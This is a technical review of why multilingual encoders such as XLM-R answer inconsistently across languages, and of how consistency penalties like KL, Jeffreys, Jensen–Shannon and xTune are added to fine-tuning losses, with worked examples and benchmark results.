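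Real encoders also record the language, but this can be harmless. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) tested encoders that match text with images. A simple classifier could identify a text's language from its vector more than 99% of the time. But erasing that information changed retrieval scores in languages with little training text by no more than 1.5 percentage points. In the table's terms, the language shift ran mostly parallel to the boundary.

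### Unequal data and shared capacity

Bafna and colleagues built their idealised encoder to test whether vectors have room for many languages. They proved that the length a vector needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages, and that about 30 extra numbers would be enough for 7,000 languages. XLM-R's vectors have 768 or 1,024 numbers, so their length probably doesn't limit the model. But the proof only shows that a good arrangement exists. Training may not find it, and a network may need many more weights to compute it from raw text.

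When Conneau and colleagues increased the number of languages in their model from 7 to 15, the languages with little training text benefited from the others, but adding more lowered accuracy in every language. They then widened the network as they added languages. A wider model with 30 languages matched the original model with 7, but an even wider one with 100 still did worse, which they attributed partly to its fixed vocabulary size. Sampling English and French more often during training improved performance in those languages but reduced it in Swahili and Urdu.

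The clearest evidence about data comes from two versions of a seven-language model, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on a much larger collection of web text. Conneau and colleagues fine-tuned both on English examples and tested them on XNLI:

| Pre-training text | English | Swahili | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 82.3% | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| Web text | 85.7% | 71.2% | 66.9% |

The accuracy gap between English and Swahili shrank from 21.5 points to 14.5. A 21.5-point gap means the first model gave different answers in the two languages at least 21.5% of the time. More capacity also narrows the gap, from 19.3 points for the base XLM-R to 15.2 for the large one.

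The amount of training text explains only part of the difference between languages. XLM-R was trained on more Russian (23.4 billion tokens) than Spanish (9.4 billion) or Bulgarian (5.5 billion), yet the large model scored lower in Russian (81.2%) than in Spanish (85.1%) or Bulgarian (84.0%). Differences in the quality of the test translations may account for some of this gap.

### Subwords and scripts

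If XLM-R splits "Tokyo" into "To" and "kyo", the first piece also appears in many unrelated words, and the network has to infer from context that the two pieces together mean a city. A larger vocabulary can keep more words whole. Conneau and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary of a 100-language model from 32,000 subwords to 256,000 and narrowed the rest of the network to keep the number of weights constant. Average XNLI accuracy rose by 2.8 points.

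Languages can also share subwords, particularly when they use the same script. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* measured this overlap as the number of subwords that two languages both use, divided by the number that either uses. Across pairs of 17 languages, the overlap had a correlation of 0.80 with the RankC of the large XLM-R. The correlation was 0.42 for how closely related the languages are and 0.34 for how near each other they are spoken. Grammatical similarity did not correlate significantly with RankC. With 53 languages, the correlation for shared subwords was 0.70, still far above the others.

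A model can answer a question differently in two related languages when the two versions of the question share few subwords. When asked where David Cameron worked, the generative model BLOOM-3b ranked London first in Russian but Moscow first in Ukrainian. The subword overlap between the two languages is 0.76 overall, but it was only 0.17 between the two versions of this question.

The RankC study concludes that facts may spread between languages mainly through shared subwords, rather than through a deeper representation of meaning. I think the correlation overstates the role of shared subwords, because many of the questions and answers are names, which languages with a Latin script often spell identically. The effect might be much weaker on XNLI, which uses everyday sentences.

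The RankC study also speculated that a larger vocabulary would lower consistency, because two languages would have fewer word fragments in common. XLM-V has a larger vocabulary than XLM-R but is slightly more consistent, which counts against this. Ai and colleagues found that XLM-R was more consistent in its early layers, where shared spelling helps most, but that its consistency dropped sharply in the last layers, while XLM-V's rose. They found almost no correlation (0.06) between how much XLM-V reduced the number of fragments per name in a language and how much consistency improved there. In many languages it barely reduced the number, though, so this was a weak test of whether splitting matters.

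They also tried writing Arabic and Bengali names in Latin letters. The main text of their paper reports no gain in consistency, but the appendix reports one for XLM-R and XLM-V. Changing the letters made little difference for versions of XLM-R that had learned to link words with their translations. A shared script may therefore matter mostly as a substitute for those links.

### What English-only fine-tuning leaves open

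Even a good encoder can become inconsistent during fine-tuning. In the idealised encoder, every English example has the same language part, so fine-tuning on English alone can't separate the effect of that part from the classifier's constant term. A classifier that ignores the language part can fit the English labels just as well as one that uses it, but only the classifier that ignores it is guaranteed to give the same answers in Japanese.

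Wu, Van Durme and Dredze (2022), in *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer is Under-specified Optimization*, tested a broader version of this idea. They suspected that many settings of the weights work well in English and only a few of them also work well in, say, Hindi. From the same starting point, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on English only and another on English and Hindi together, then blended the two sets of weights:

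$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{both}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{English}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the blended model is the English-only model, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the bilingual one. Wu and colleagues tested the blends with mBERT and the large XLM-R on four tasks, including XNLI, using English and Arabic as source languages and eight target languages. As $\alpha$ increased, performance in the source language stayed about the same, while performance in the target language rose smoothly. Someone who looked only at English results would have had no reason to prefer either the English-only or the bilingual model.

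Blending only the encoder's weights gave similar results to blending all the weights, while blending only the classifier's had a negligible effect. So the variation comes mostly from how fine-tuning moves the vectors, and less from where it puts the boundary than the idealised example suggests. XLM-R's target-language performance was also less sensitive to changes in the weights than mBERT's, which may be one reason XLM-R transfers better.

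The choice of weights depends partly on chance, since each run starts with different random weights in the classifier and goes through the examples in a different order. Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Use English Dev*, fine-tuned mBERT ten times on each of two English training sets. From each run they kept the version with the best English score:

| Test | Language | Lowest accuracy in 10 runs | Highest accuracy in 10 runs |
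|---|---|---|---|
| MLDoc (sorting documents) | English | 96.8% | 97.7% |
| MLDoc | French | 63.4% | 78.4% |
| MLDoc | Japanese | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| XNLI | English | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| XNLI | Thai | 51.0% | 55.3% |
| XNLI | Swahili | 47.8% | 50.9% |

Two of these models could be almost equally accurate in English but differ by 15 points in French. The variation was smaller on XNLI, whose test items are translations of the same English sentences. Still, researchers who run each of two training methods only once could easily mistake a lucky run for a better method.

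Accuracy in English sometimes rose as accuracy in other languages fell. Keung and colleagues compared pairs of saved versions whose accuracy in another language differed by at least half a point. The version that was better in that language also had the higher English score only 35% of the time for Turkish on XNLI and 42% for Japanese on MLDoc, both below the 50% expected by chance. They suspect that English fine-tuning overwrites some of what mBERT learned about other languages during pre-training.

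Wu and colleagues suggest constraining the choice of weights with a few examples in the target language, machine-translated data, or an extra term in the training objective. They note that no existing technique constrains it completely.

### Consistency from layer to layer

An encoder changes a text's vectors layer by layer, so the differences between languages can grow or shrink from one layer to the next. Ai and colleagues looked for the layers where this happens. They ran their test of English statements containing a foreign name on the base, large and 10-billion-parameter versions of XLM-R, with the name written in each of 52 languages. To get early answers from intermediate layers, they fed each layer's vectors directly into the model's output step, a technique known as the logit lens. They then used RankC to compare the top guesses with those for the all-English statement.

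The model's answers were fairly consistent when the name in the English sentence was written in German or Indonesian, which use the Latin script. For names in Arabic and Tamil, consistency was low from the first layers. The gap between the two groups began to narrow partway through the network but widened again later. Ai and colleagues call this a consistency bottleneck. As a baseline, they also hid the name. Consistency for dissimilar languages was close to that baseline, so using a Tamil name was often little better than leaving the name out.

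Across all 52 languages, consistency was lower for those that use a non-Latin script, belong to a family other than Indo-European or are spoken outside Europe. In the encoders, the difference was largest for script. The three groupings overlap a good deal, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

A larger model did not remove the bottleneck. *Larger-Scale Transformers for Multilingual Masked Language Modeling* (2021) introduced versions of XLM-R with up to 10.7 billion weights, which scored higher than earlier versions on cross-lingual accuracy tests. In the largest version that Ai and colleagues tested, internal representations were more similar across languages, but the answers were not much more consistent. They concluded that similar representations may be necessary for consistency but are not sufficient. This follows from the margin argument, because only the part of the remaining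 difference that crosses a boundary changes the answer.

These results come from models that fill in blanks from memory, without a fine-tuned classifier. They are most relevant to claims that require the system to recall something about a name, and less relevant to comparing a claim with evidence provided in the input.

### Teaching the encoder that words match

Two modified versions of XLM-R had extra training that linked words across languages. XLM-Align was trained with an added objective that matched words with their translations. XLM-R-CS is the base XLM-R with further pre-training on code-switched text, in which the names of people, places and things within a sentence are in another language.

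XLM-Align and XLM-R-CS were both clearly more consistent than the ordinary XLM-R, especially for languages with non-Latin scripts. XLM-Align reduced the bottleneck most, with higher consistency from the middle layers onwards. In XLM-R-CS, the gap between similar and dissimilar languages narrowed in the middle layers, and the bottleneck moved to later ones. Ai and colleagues also tested generative models fine-tuned to follow instructions, some of them on tasks in many languages. This fine-tuning gave little or no improvement, so examples in many languages may improve consistency less than training that matches words directly across languages.

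XLM-R-CS's extra training used sentences containing a foreign name, and so did the test, so some of its gain may come from familiarity with this unusual kind of text. XLM-Align's result is more persuasive because its training resembled the test less closely.

Conneau and colleagues decided that XLM-R could do without translated pairs based on its accuracy on XNLI. They didn't measure consistency, so word alignment could still be worth the effort for a developer who cares about agreement between languages.

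### Changing a fact in English

The RankC study tested whether two languages share a stored fact by changing it in one and checking whether the answer changed in the other. It used ROME, a technique that replaces one fact with another by altering a few of a model's weights. ROME did not work on encoders, so the experiment used BLOOM-3b.

The team inserted falsehoods in English, for example that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft. They then asked the same question in four other languages and compared the model's probabilities for the true and false answers, scaled to add up to 100%. Averaging their six test questions gives these results:

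| Language | RankC with English | Share for the false answer before | Share for the false answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 4% | 65% |
| Spanish | 52% | 4% | 76% |
| Vietnamese | 49% | 3% | 74% |
| Hungarian | 26% | 6% | 31% |
| Greek | 24% | 4% | 18% |

After the edit, the false answer scored higher than the correct one on all six questions in Spanish and Vietnamese, and on none in Hungarian or Greek. This is good evidence that the model uses some of the same weights for these facts in English, Spanish and Vietnamese. The edit also had some effect in Hungarian and Greek, where the false answer's score moved closer to the correct one's.

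Before the edit, the model gave Apple an unscaled probability of 41% in English and Microsoft 2.2%. Afterwards the figures were 0.14% and 0.61%, so Microsoft was ahead only because Apple's probability had fallen so far. The false answer became less likely in English on five of the six questions. The edit therefore mostly spread the loss of the old fact to Spanish and Vietnamese, with little sign that the model had learned the new one.

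The choice of languages is another weakness. BLOOM's official training languages include Spanish and Vietnamese but not Hungarian or Greek. On the study's factual questions, BLOOM-3b was right 41.0% of the time in Spanish and 16.2% in Hungarian. The experiment therefore can't show whether an edit fails to spread because the model is inconsistent between two languages or because it has learned little of one of them. The experiment also covers only four distinct subjects, and the same pattern may not hold for XLM-R.

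### Late failures in generative models

Researchers have traced errors more closely in generative models. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M questions drawn from a set of 2,619 facts. They used the logit lens to follow the rank of the right answer through the models' layers, in English and in the language of the question.

In LLaMA2, the right answer began to rise in rank at about layer 12, often in English even when the question was in another language. After layer 28, the model switched to the language of the question. When the final answer was wrong, the right one had often ranked near the top in the middle layers, then fell below a wrong answer during the switch. For example, when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the model had "Ottawa" in its middle layers but answered "Toronto" in Chinese. BLOOM showed a similar pattern,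 except that its middle layers favoured a mixture of European languages. Replacing LLaMA2's last layers with a simpler calculation raised its average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1%, which supports the idea that those layers were losing correct answers.

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, place the problem earlier in the model. They gave Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models multiple-choice questions and measured how strongly each layer favoured the answers' English wording over their wording in the question's language. The smaller models mostly favoured English in their middle layers. The larger ones leaned more towards the question's language, and the more a model did this in a given language, the less consistent its answers in that language tended to be. For all three Qwen models, the correlation between this leaning and consistency was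 −0.9 on a test in 10 languages, but it ranged from −0.4 to zero on a test in 122 languages.

The difference between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues' models had to produce a name in the right language, so they could find the fact and then fail to translate it. In Lim and colleagues' tests the answer was a letter such as A or B, which is the same in every language, so a failure to translate it can't explain the inconsistency. *DEPART* (2026) also suggests a cause that arises before the model words its answer. In the generative models it studied, the most robust predictor of accuracy gaps between languages was how closely a language's internal representations matched the English ones. Heavy splitting into subwords had no clear effect on average, but it helped determine which languages a particular model failed on.

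An encoder with a classifier is more like the multiple-choice case. The label *supported* doesn't need translating, so the failure that Wang and colleagues describe has no direct equivalent. XLM-R's last layers could still make answers differ between languages, because they were pre-trained to predict subwords in a particular language and the classifier uses their output. Ai and colleagues' finding that the gap widens in later layers fits this explanation. But fine-tuning changes those layers, and none of these studies traced a claim through a fine-tuned XLM-R. Wu and colleagues' blending experiment comes closest. It locates most of the problem in the encoder's weights but doesn't show which layers are responsible.

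## How a consistency term is added to the training loss

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to lower a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives correct labels a low probability. English labels alone don't determine how the model will answer in other languages, so a developer can add a term to the loss that grows as the model's outputs for a text and its translation become more different. This term is called a consistency regulariser.

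### The loss for one pair of texts

Chang and colleagues, whose XFEVER dataset supplied the Roman Atwood example, train on pairs made up of an English example and its translation. Both have the same label $y$. The model outputs probabilities $p$ for the English text and $\tilde{p}$ for the translation, and the loss for the pair is

$$L = -\log p_y - \log \tilde{p}_y + \lambda\, R(p, \tilde{p})$$

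The first two terms are cross-entropies. When an example has one correct label, its cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that label. It is zero when the probability is 100% and grows as the probability falls. $R$ is the penalty for disagreement, and $\lambda$ is a weight the developer chooses.

Suppose the right label for a claim is *supported*. The model's probabilities for *supported*, *refuted* and *not enough information* are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 in English, but 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10 in Japanese, so it answers *refuted* in Japanese. The cross-entropies, using natural logarithms, are 0.11 in English and 0.92 in Japanese, so training would mostly change the Japanese answer even without a consistency penalty.

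Training in pairs also increases the share of English. XFEVER has five target languages, so each English example appears five times, once with each translation, and half of the cross-entropy terms are English. In ordinary translate-train, English is one of six languages. A fair test of the penalty therefore compares training with it to training on the same pairs at $\lambda = 0$.

### Measuring how far apart two outputs are

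The usual choice for $R$ is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde{p}) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{\tilde{p}_k}$$

The KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities for each label, then averages these logarithms using $p$ as the weights. It is zero when the two outputs are equal and positive otherwise. In the example, it is 0.730 − 0.147 − 0.032, or about 0.55.

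Swapping the two outputs gives about 0.75, because the weights now come from the Japanese output. That output puts half its probability on *refuted*, where the two languages differ by the largest ratio. Adding the two directions together gives a symmetric measure, the Jeffreys divergence, which is 1.30 here:

$$J(p, \tilde{p}) = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde{p}) + \mathrm{KL}(\tilde{p} \,\|\, p)$$

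The Jensen–Shannon divergence is also symmetric, but it compares each output with the average of the two, $m = (p + \tilde{p})/2$. Nielsen (2019), in *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances*, gives the standard definition:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, \tilde{p}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde{p} \,\|\, m)$$

The average output in the example is (0.65, 0.29, 0.06). The English output is 0.17 from it and the Japanese output 0.13, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.15. (The XFEVER paper prints the second term with its arguments reversed, as $\mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, \tilde{p})$. That formula would give 0.147 here, or 0.179 if the languages swapped places, so it isn't symmetric as the paper intends.)

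KL and Jeffreys have no upper limit, whereas Jensen–Shannon can't exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69. The limit matters when a bad translation has changed the right answer. Suppose the model judges both versions correctly, giving 99.8% to *supported* in English, 99.8% to *refuted* in Japanese and 0.1% to each of the other labels. The Jeffreys penalty for this pair is 13.8, and the Jensen–Shannon penalty is 0.68.

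Because the scales differ, the same $\lambda$ can give a strong penalty or a weak one. Chang and colleagues normally set it to 1, but for the large XLM-R they reduced it to 0.25 for Jeffreys, since Jensen–Shannon is never more than a quarter of Jeffreys. In the example, the Jeffreys penalty with a weight of 0.25 is still more than twice the Jensen–Shannon penalty, 0.33 against 0.15. Jeffreys is about eight times Jensen–Shannon when two outputs are close, so a weight of 0.125 would have matched the two penalties better.

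### Which of the two answers moves

The gradient of a penalty determines how training changes each score. For a fixed target $t$ and a model output $q$ with scores $z_k$, the gradient has a simple form, which *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) derives:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, q)}{\partial z_k} = q_k - t_k$$

Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. With the English output as a fixed target, the consistency term pushes the Japanese score for *supported* up by 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. The cross-entropy terms use a target of 1 for the right label, so they push the English score up by 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 and the Japanese score up by 1 − 0.40 = 0.60.

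Chang and colleagues chose $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde{p})$ as their one-way penalty because they expected the English answer to be the better one and wanted to pull the translation towards it. *Enhancing Cross-lingual Natural Language Inference by Soft Prompting with Multilingual Verbalizer* (2023) uses a one-way penalty for a similar purpose, to bring the answer to a question with some foreign words in it closer to the answer to the original. But the formula alone doesn't hold the English output still. Unless the developer fixes it, it moves too, because its own scores have a gradient:

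$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde{p})}{\partial z_k} = p_k \left( \log \frac{p_k}{\tilde{p}_k} - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde{p}) \right)$$

A developer can fix an output with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat it as a constant when calculating the update. The value of the loss stays the same, but no gradient flows through that output. In their method xTune, Zheng and colleagues apply this to both halves of the Jeffreys divergence:

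$$\mathrm{KL}_S(p, \tilde{p}) = \mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{stopgrad}(p) \,\|\, \tilde{p}) + \mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{stopgrad}(\tilde{p}) \,\|\, p)$$

Each output serves as a target for the other and stays fixed for only one update, since both come from the same weights and the model recalculates them at the next step. The table gives the push on the *supported* score in the example, with $\lambda = 1$.

| Term | Push in English | Push in Japanese |
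|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropies | +0.10 | +0.60 |
| One-way KL, nothing fixed | −0.23 | +0.50 |
| One-way KL, English fixed | 0 | +0.50 |
| Jeffreys, nothing fixed | −0.73 | +1.13 |
| Jeffreys, stopped gradients (xTune) | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Jensen–Shannon, nothing fixed | −0.07 | +0.12 |

Most of these penalties lower the score of the correct English answer. With xTune's version, the net push on that score is −0.40, so training temporarily makes the model less sure of an answer it had right. The downward push weakens as the Japanese answer improves and disappears once the outputs match, after which only the labels have an effect.

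Methods differ on whether to stop gradients in the consistency term. Removing the stop-gradients from xTune lowered its average score by 0.5 points. The XFEVER formulas include no stop-gradients, and *Improving Zero-shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation by Leveraging Cross-lingual Consistency Regularization* (2023) deliberately lets gradients flow through both sides of a KL penalty when training a translation system.

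The order of the arguments matters even with a fixed target. If the Japanese output gives *supported* almost no probability, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde{p})$ with English fixed still pushes the Japanese *supported* score up by about 0.90. With the arguments reversed, this push shrinks towards zero. Jensen–Shannon has a similar weakness. For the confident disagreement with 99.8% on each side, its push on the English *supported* score is only 0.004, compared with 1.02 for Jeffreys with nothing fixed. Such a small push limits the damage from a bad translation, but the penalty also barely corrects a confident Japanese error.

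### Distances between internal vectors

A penalty can also act on the vectors inside the model. Chang and colleagues tried this at two points, the encoder's output and the last layer before the label scores. If $h$ and $\tilde{h}$ are the vectors for the two texts, their two measures are squared error and cosine distance:

$$R = \|h - \tilde{h}\|^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = 1 - \frac{h \cdot \tilde{h}}{\|h\|\,\|\tilde{h}\|}$$

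The English text at (2, 1) and its two translations from the previous section show what these measures miss.

| Penalty | Translation A (answer changed) | Translation B (answer kept) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Cosine distance | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Jeffreys on the outputs | 1.26 | 0 |

Both vector distances penalise the harmless translation more than the one that changed the answer. The output penalty responds only to movement across the boundary between the labels. Another problem with cosine distance is that it ignores length. The vector (1, 0.5) points in the same direction as the English one, so the cosine distance between them is zero, but its margin is −3 and the model would give the other answer.

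Vector penalties can be useful when there are no label probabilities to compare. A search engine, for instance, ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) applies a Jensen–Shannon penalty to the vectors of English documents and their translations, and adds a contrastive loss that matches English queries to documents in the other language.

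### xTune's four ways of altering a text

xTune doesn't depend on having translations. Its penalty compares a text with any altered copy that should have the same answer, and Zheng and colleagues tried four kinds of alteration:

- **Subword sampling** splits the same sentence into different pieces. XLM-R's tokeniser normally picks the most probable split, but it can also sample others, so a word that is usually whole may arrive in fragments.
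- **Gaussian noise** adds small random numbers to the vectors that represent the input subwords. The text itself doesn't change.
- **Code-switch substitution** replaces randomly chosen words with translations from a bilingual dictionary.
- **Machine translation** replaces the whole text.

For classification, they recommend machine translation where a system is available, then code-switching, subword sampling and noise, in that order. Code-switching needs only word lists, though the collection they used had none from English to Swahili or Urdu. Code-switching worked less well for tasks that label individual words, where a badly chosen dictionary entry can do more damage.

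### Example consistency and model consistency

xTune has two penalties. Example consistency compares one model's outputs for two versions of a text. If $f(x;\theta)$ is the output of a model with weights $\theta$, $D$ is the training set and $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the altered copy of $x$, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{R}_1 = \sum_{x \in D} \mathrm{KL}_S\bigl(f(x;\theta),\, f(\mathcal{A}(x);\theta)\bigr)$$

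The consistency term is easy to calculate when the model gives one answer per text. It's harder when the model labels every word, for example with its part of speech. "The red car stopped" has four words, while its Spanish translation, "El coche rojo se detuvo", has five. The second word is an adjective in English and a noun in Spanish, so a penalty that compared words by position would push the model towards labelling *coche* as an adjective. An automatic word aligner could match the words, but Zheng and colleagues didn't use one because its mistakes would add noise.

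The same difficulty affects questions whose answer is a stretch of the text, because the answer starts and ends at different places in the translation. For those tasks they apply example consistency only to milder alterations. When subword sampling or code-switching changes the number of subwords, they compare only the positions that haven't changed.

Model consistency avoids the matching problem by giving two models the same text. One is a model that has already been fine-tuned, with its weights frozen at $\theta^*$. The other is still in training:

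$$\mathcal{R}_2 = \sum_{x \in D_{\mathcal{A}}} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(f(x;\theta^*) \,\|\, f(x;\theta)\bigr)$$

Here $D_{\mathcal{A}}$ is the training set with altered copies added. Both models receive the same sentence, "El coche rojo se detuvo", so their outputs for *coche* can be matched without a separate alignment step. The frozen model's probabilities serve as provisional labels for this sentence, which has no human labels, so this is a form of self-training.

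Those provisional labels include the frozen model's errors. If that model labels a Spanish noun as an adjective, the penalty trains the new model to do the same. Model consistency also never compares two languages, so it can pass on agreement the frozen model already has, but by itself it does not penalise a model for treating English and Spanish differently.

The full procedure combines the two penalties in two stages:

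1. Choose a kind of alteration. Fine-tune a model on the English examples to minimise the ordinary label loss plus $\mathcal{R}_1$.
2. Freeze a copy of the resulting model.
3. Build the larger training set $D_{\mathcal{A}}$ by adding an altered copy of each example, such as its translation.
4. Fine-tune a model on this larger set. For each text, compare its output with the output for another altered copy, which gives $\mathcal{R}_1$, and with the frozen model's output for the same text, which gives $\mathcal{R}_2$.
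5. Update the weights to lower the total loss, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until training ends:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{R}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{R}_2$$

The finished model works alone, so xTune adds computation only during training. Steps 1, 3 and 4 can each use a different alteration. For XNLI, where each pair of sentences has a single label, Zheng and colleagues used machine translation throughout when translations were available. For part-of-speech labelling, they added translations in step 3 and used subword sampling for example consistency.

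They tried weights of 1, 2 and 5 for $\lambda_1$, and 5 worked best on all seven tasks, with or without translations. Since 5 was the highest weight they tried, an even higher one might have worked better.

### Does the penalty also reduce overconfidence?

A model is overconfident if, for example, it is right less than 95% of the time on the answers to which it gives a probability of 95%. One remedy is the confidence penalty of Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, which rewards outputs with high entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

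$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

With three labels, the entropy of the model's output ranges from zero, when all the probability is on one label, to 1.10, when it is split evenly. Pereyra and colleagues subtract a multiple of this entropy from the usual loss, so training favours less certain outputs.

Chang and colleagues argue that a consistency penalty includes this one. A KL divergence equals a cross-entropy minus an entropy, where the general cross-entropy is $H(p, \tilde{p}) = -\sum_k p_k \log \tilde{p}_k$. The Jeffreys penalty can therefore be written as

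$$\lambda J = -\lambda H(p) - \lambda H(\tilde{p}) + \lambda\bigl(H(p, \tilde{p}) + H(\tilde{p}, p)\bigr)$$

The first two terms are exactly the confidence penalty, applied once for each language. They can have a real effect when the outputs differ. In the worked example with nothing fixed, the Jeffreys divergence pushes the English *supported* score down by 0.73, and the entropy term accounts for 0.24 of that.

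The formulas also lead to two objections, neither of which appears in the XFEVER paper. The cross-entropies in the last bracket cancel the entropy terms completely whenever the two outputs agree:

| Output in both languages | Entropy terms | Cross-entropy terms | Jeffreys penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | −2.20 | +2.20 | 0 |
| (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | −0.75 | +0.75 | 0 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | −0.22 | +0.22 | 0 |

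A true confidence penalty would be 1.97 lower for the first row than for the last. The consistency penalty is the same for both, so it does not discourage a model from being equally overconfident in both languages.

The consistency penalty can also fall because the model becomes more confident, even if its scores in the two languages get no closer. Suppose a two-label classifier's logit for *true* exceeds the other label's by 2 in English and by 0 in Japanese. The Jeffreys penalty is 0.76. If training raises these leads to 6 and 4, they still differ by 2, but the probabilities of *true* rise to 99.8% and 98.2%, and the penalty falls to 0.03.

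The other objection is that the two entropy terms in xTune's version of the penalty have no effect on training. xTune stops the gradient through the outputs used to compute these terms, so their entropy is treated as a constant and contributes nothing to the gradient. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) uses the same fact to train a model on its own predictions.

Stopped gradients can still make a model less confident, by a different route. For the English text, the label and the penalty together have the same gradient as a single cross-entropy, multiplied by $1 + \lambda$, with a mixed target:

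$$t = \frac{y + \lambda \tilde{p}}{1 + \lambda}$$

Here $y$ is the label written as probabilities, (1, 0, 0). At $\lambda = 1$ the English target in the example becomes (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), and at $\lambda = 5$ it becomes (0.50, 0.42, 0.08). This resembles label smoothing, a standard technique that replaces a certain label with a slightly uncertain one, except that the uncertainty comes from the other language's output. Training makes the English answer less confident where the Japanese one is uncertain, but has the same effect as using the label alone where both are already confident and alike.

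In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained two image classifiers side by side with a Jeffreys penalty on differences between their outputs for the same image. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the penalty raised the entropy of the predictions, which is consistent with Chang and colleagues' argument.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also added a term that rewards low entropy, the reverse of a confidence penalty, and this reduced disagreement slightly further on all five of their datasets. On ImageNet, separately trained models disagreed on 15.2% of images with ordinary training, 11.5% with the Jeffreys penalty and 11.1% with both terms. Training can therefore make a model more consistent while pushing it towards more confident answers.

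Chang and colleagues measured better calibration with the symmetric penalties, as a later section describes. That result supports using these penalties, but it doesn't show that the entropy terms caused the improvement.

### Why the labels are still needed

A model that gives the same output for every input gets a perfect consistency score, and it also minimizes these penalties. The KL, Jeffreys and Jensen–Shannon divergences are zero, and if the model also gives every text the same vector, so are the squared error and the cosine distance. The same problem occurs in research on images. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) contains a proof for squared error, and *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) contains one for cosine distance.

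The cosine proof shows that a constant output gives the lowest possible loss with or without a stop-gradient. A stop-gradient can change the path of training so that the model is less likely to reach this solution, but a low penalty is still no evidence that the model has learned anything.

Uninformative answers can satisfy other kinds of consistency too. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) describes a method for finding a model's beliefs by comparing a statement with its negation. The two probabilities should add up to one, but assigning 50% to every statement satisfies that condition. The method therefore adds a second term that penalises probabilities near 50%.

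The cross-entropy terms in the XFEVER loss penalize a model that gives the same output for every input. About 56% of the training examples are *supported*, 24% *refuted* and 20% *not enough information*. The best constant output uses these shares as the label probabilities, and its cross-entropies add up to an average of 1.97 per pair. A model that gives each text its correct label with near certainty has a loss close to zero, so training favors this over a constant output if the model can learn the task.

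The comparison may differ early in training. In the worked example, with a Jeffreys penalty and $\lambda = 1$, the labels contribute 1.02 to the loss and the penalty contributes 1.30, for a total of 2.33 after rounding. If every pair were like that, the constant answer would have a lower loss. A very heavy penalty could therefore reward a model for ignoring the text before it has learned to use it.

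Without labels, training needs another reference for the answers. xTune's model consistency uses a frozen model, and *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a KL penalty that keeps a generative model close to its original version. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes training the model's answers in each language towards its own English answers or towards its answers pooled across languages.

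Such anchors can stop a model from giving every claim the same answer, but they don't supply the correct answer to an unlabelled claim. Suppose a model answers *refuted* in English and *supported* in Japanese, and the Japanese answer is correct. Training it towards the English answer would make it consistent but wrong in both languages.

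## Fine-tuning experiments on inference, question answering and labelling

Zheng and colleagues tested xTune on seven datasets from XTREME. In XNLI the model decides how two sentences relate, and in PAWS-X it decides whether they mean the same thing. In XQuAD, MLQA and TyDiQA it marks the part of a passage that answers a question. In the other two datasets it labels every word, in one case with its part of speech (33 languages) and in the other with whether it belongs to a name (40 languages). The English training sets range from 392,000 examples for XNLI to 3,700 for TyDiQA.

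Each test had two settings, one with only English training examples and one that added machine translations of them into all the target languages. The table gives the results for the large XLM-R. XNLI and PAWS-X scores are accuracies. The others are F1 scores, which combine how much of the right answer the model found with how much of what it marked was right.

| Dataset | XLM-R, English only | xTune, English only | XLM-R, with translations | xTune, with translations |
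|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 79.2 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 84.8 |
| PAWS-X | 86.4 | 89.8 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| Parts of speech | 72.6 | 78.5 | – | 79.3 |
| Names | 65.4 | 69.3 | – | 69.9 |
| XQuAD | 76.6 | 79.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| MLQA | 71.6 | 74.4 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| TyDiQA | 65.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 | 75.4 |

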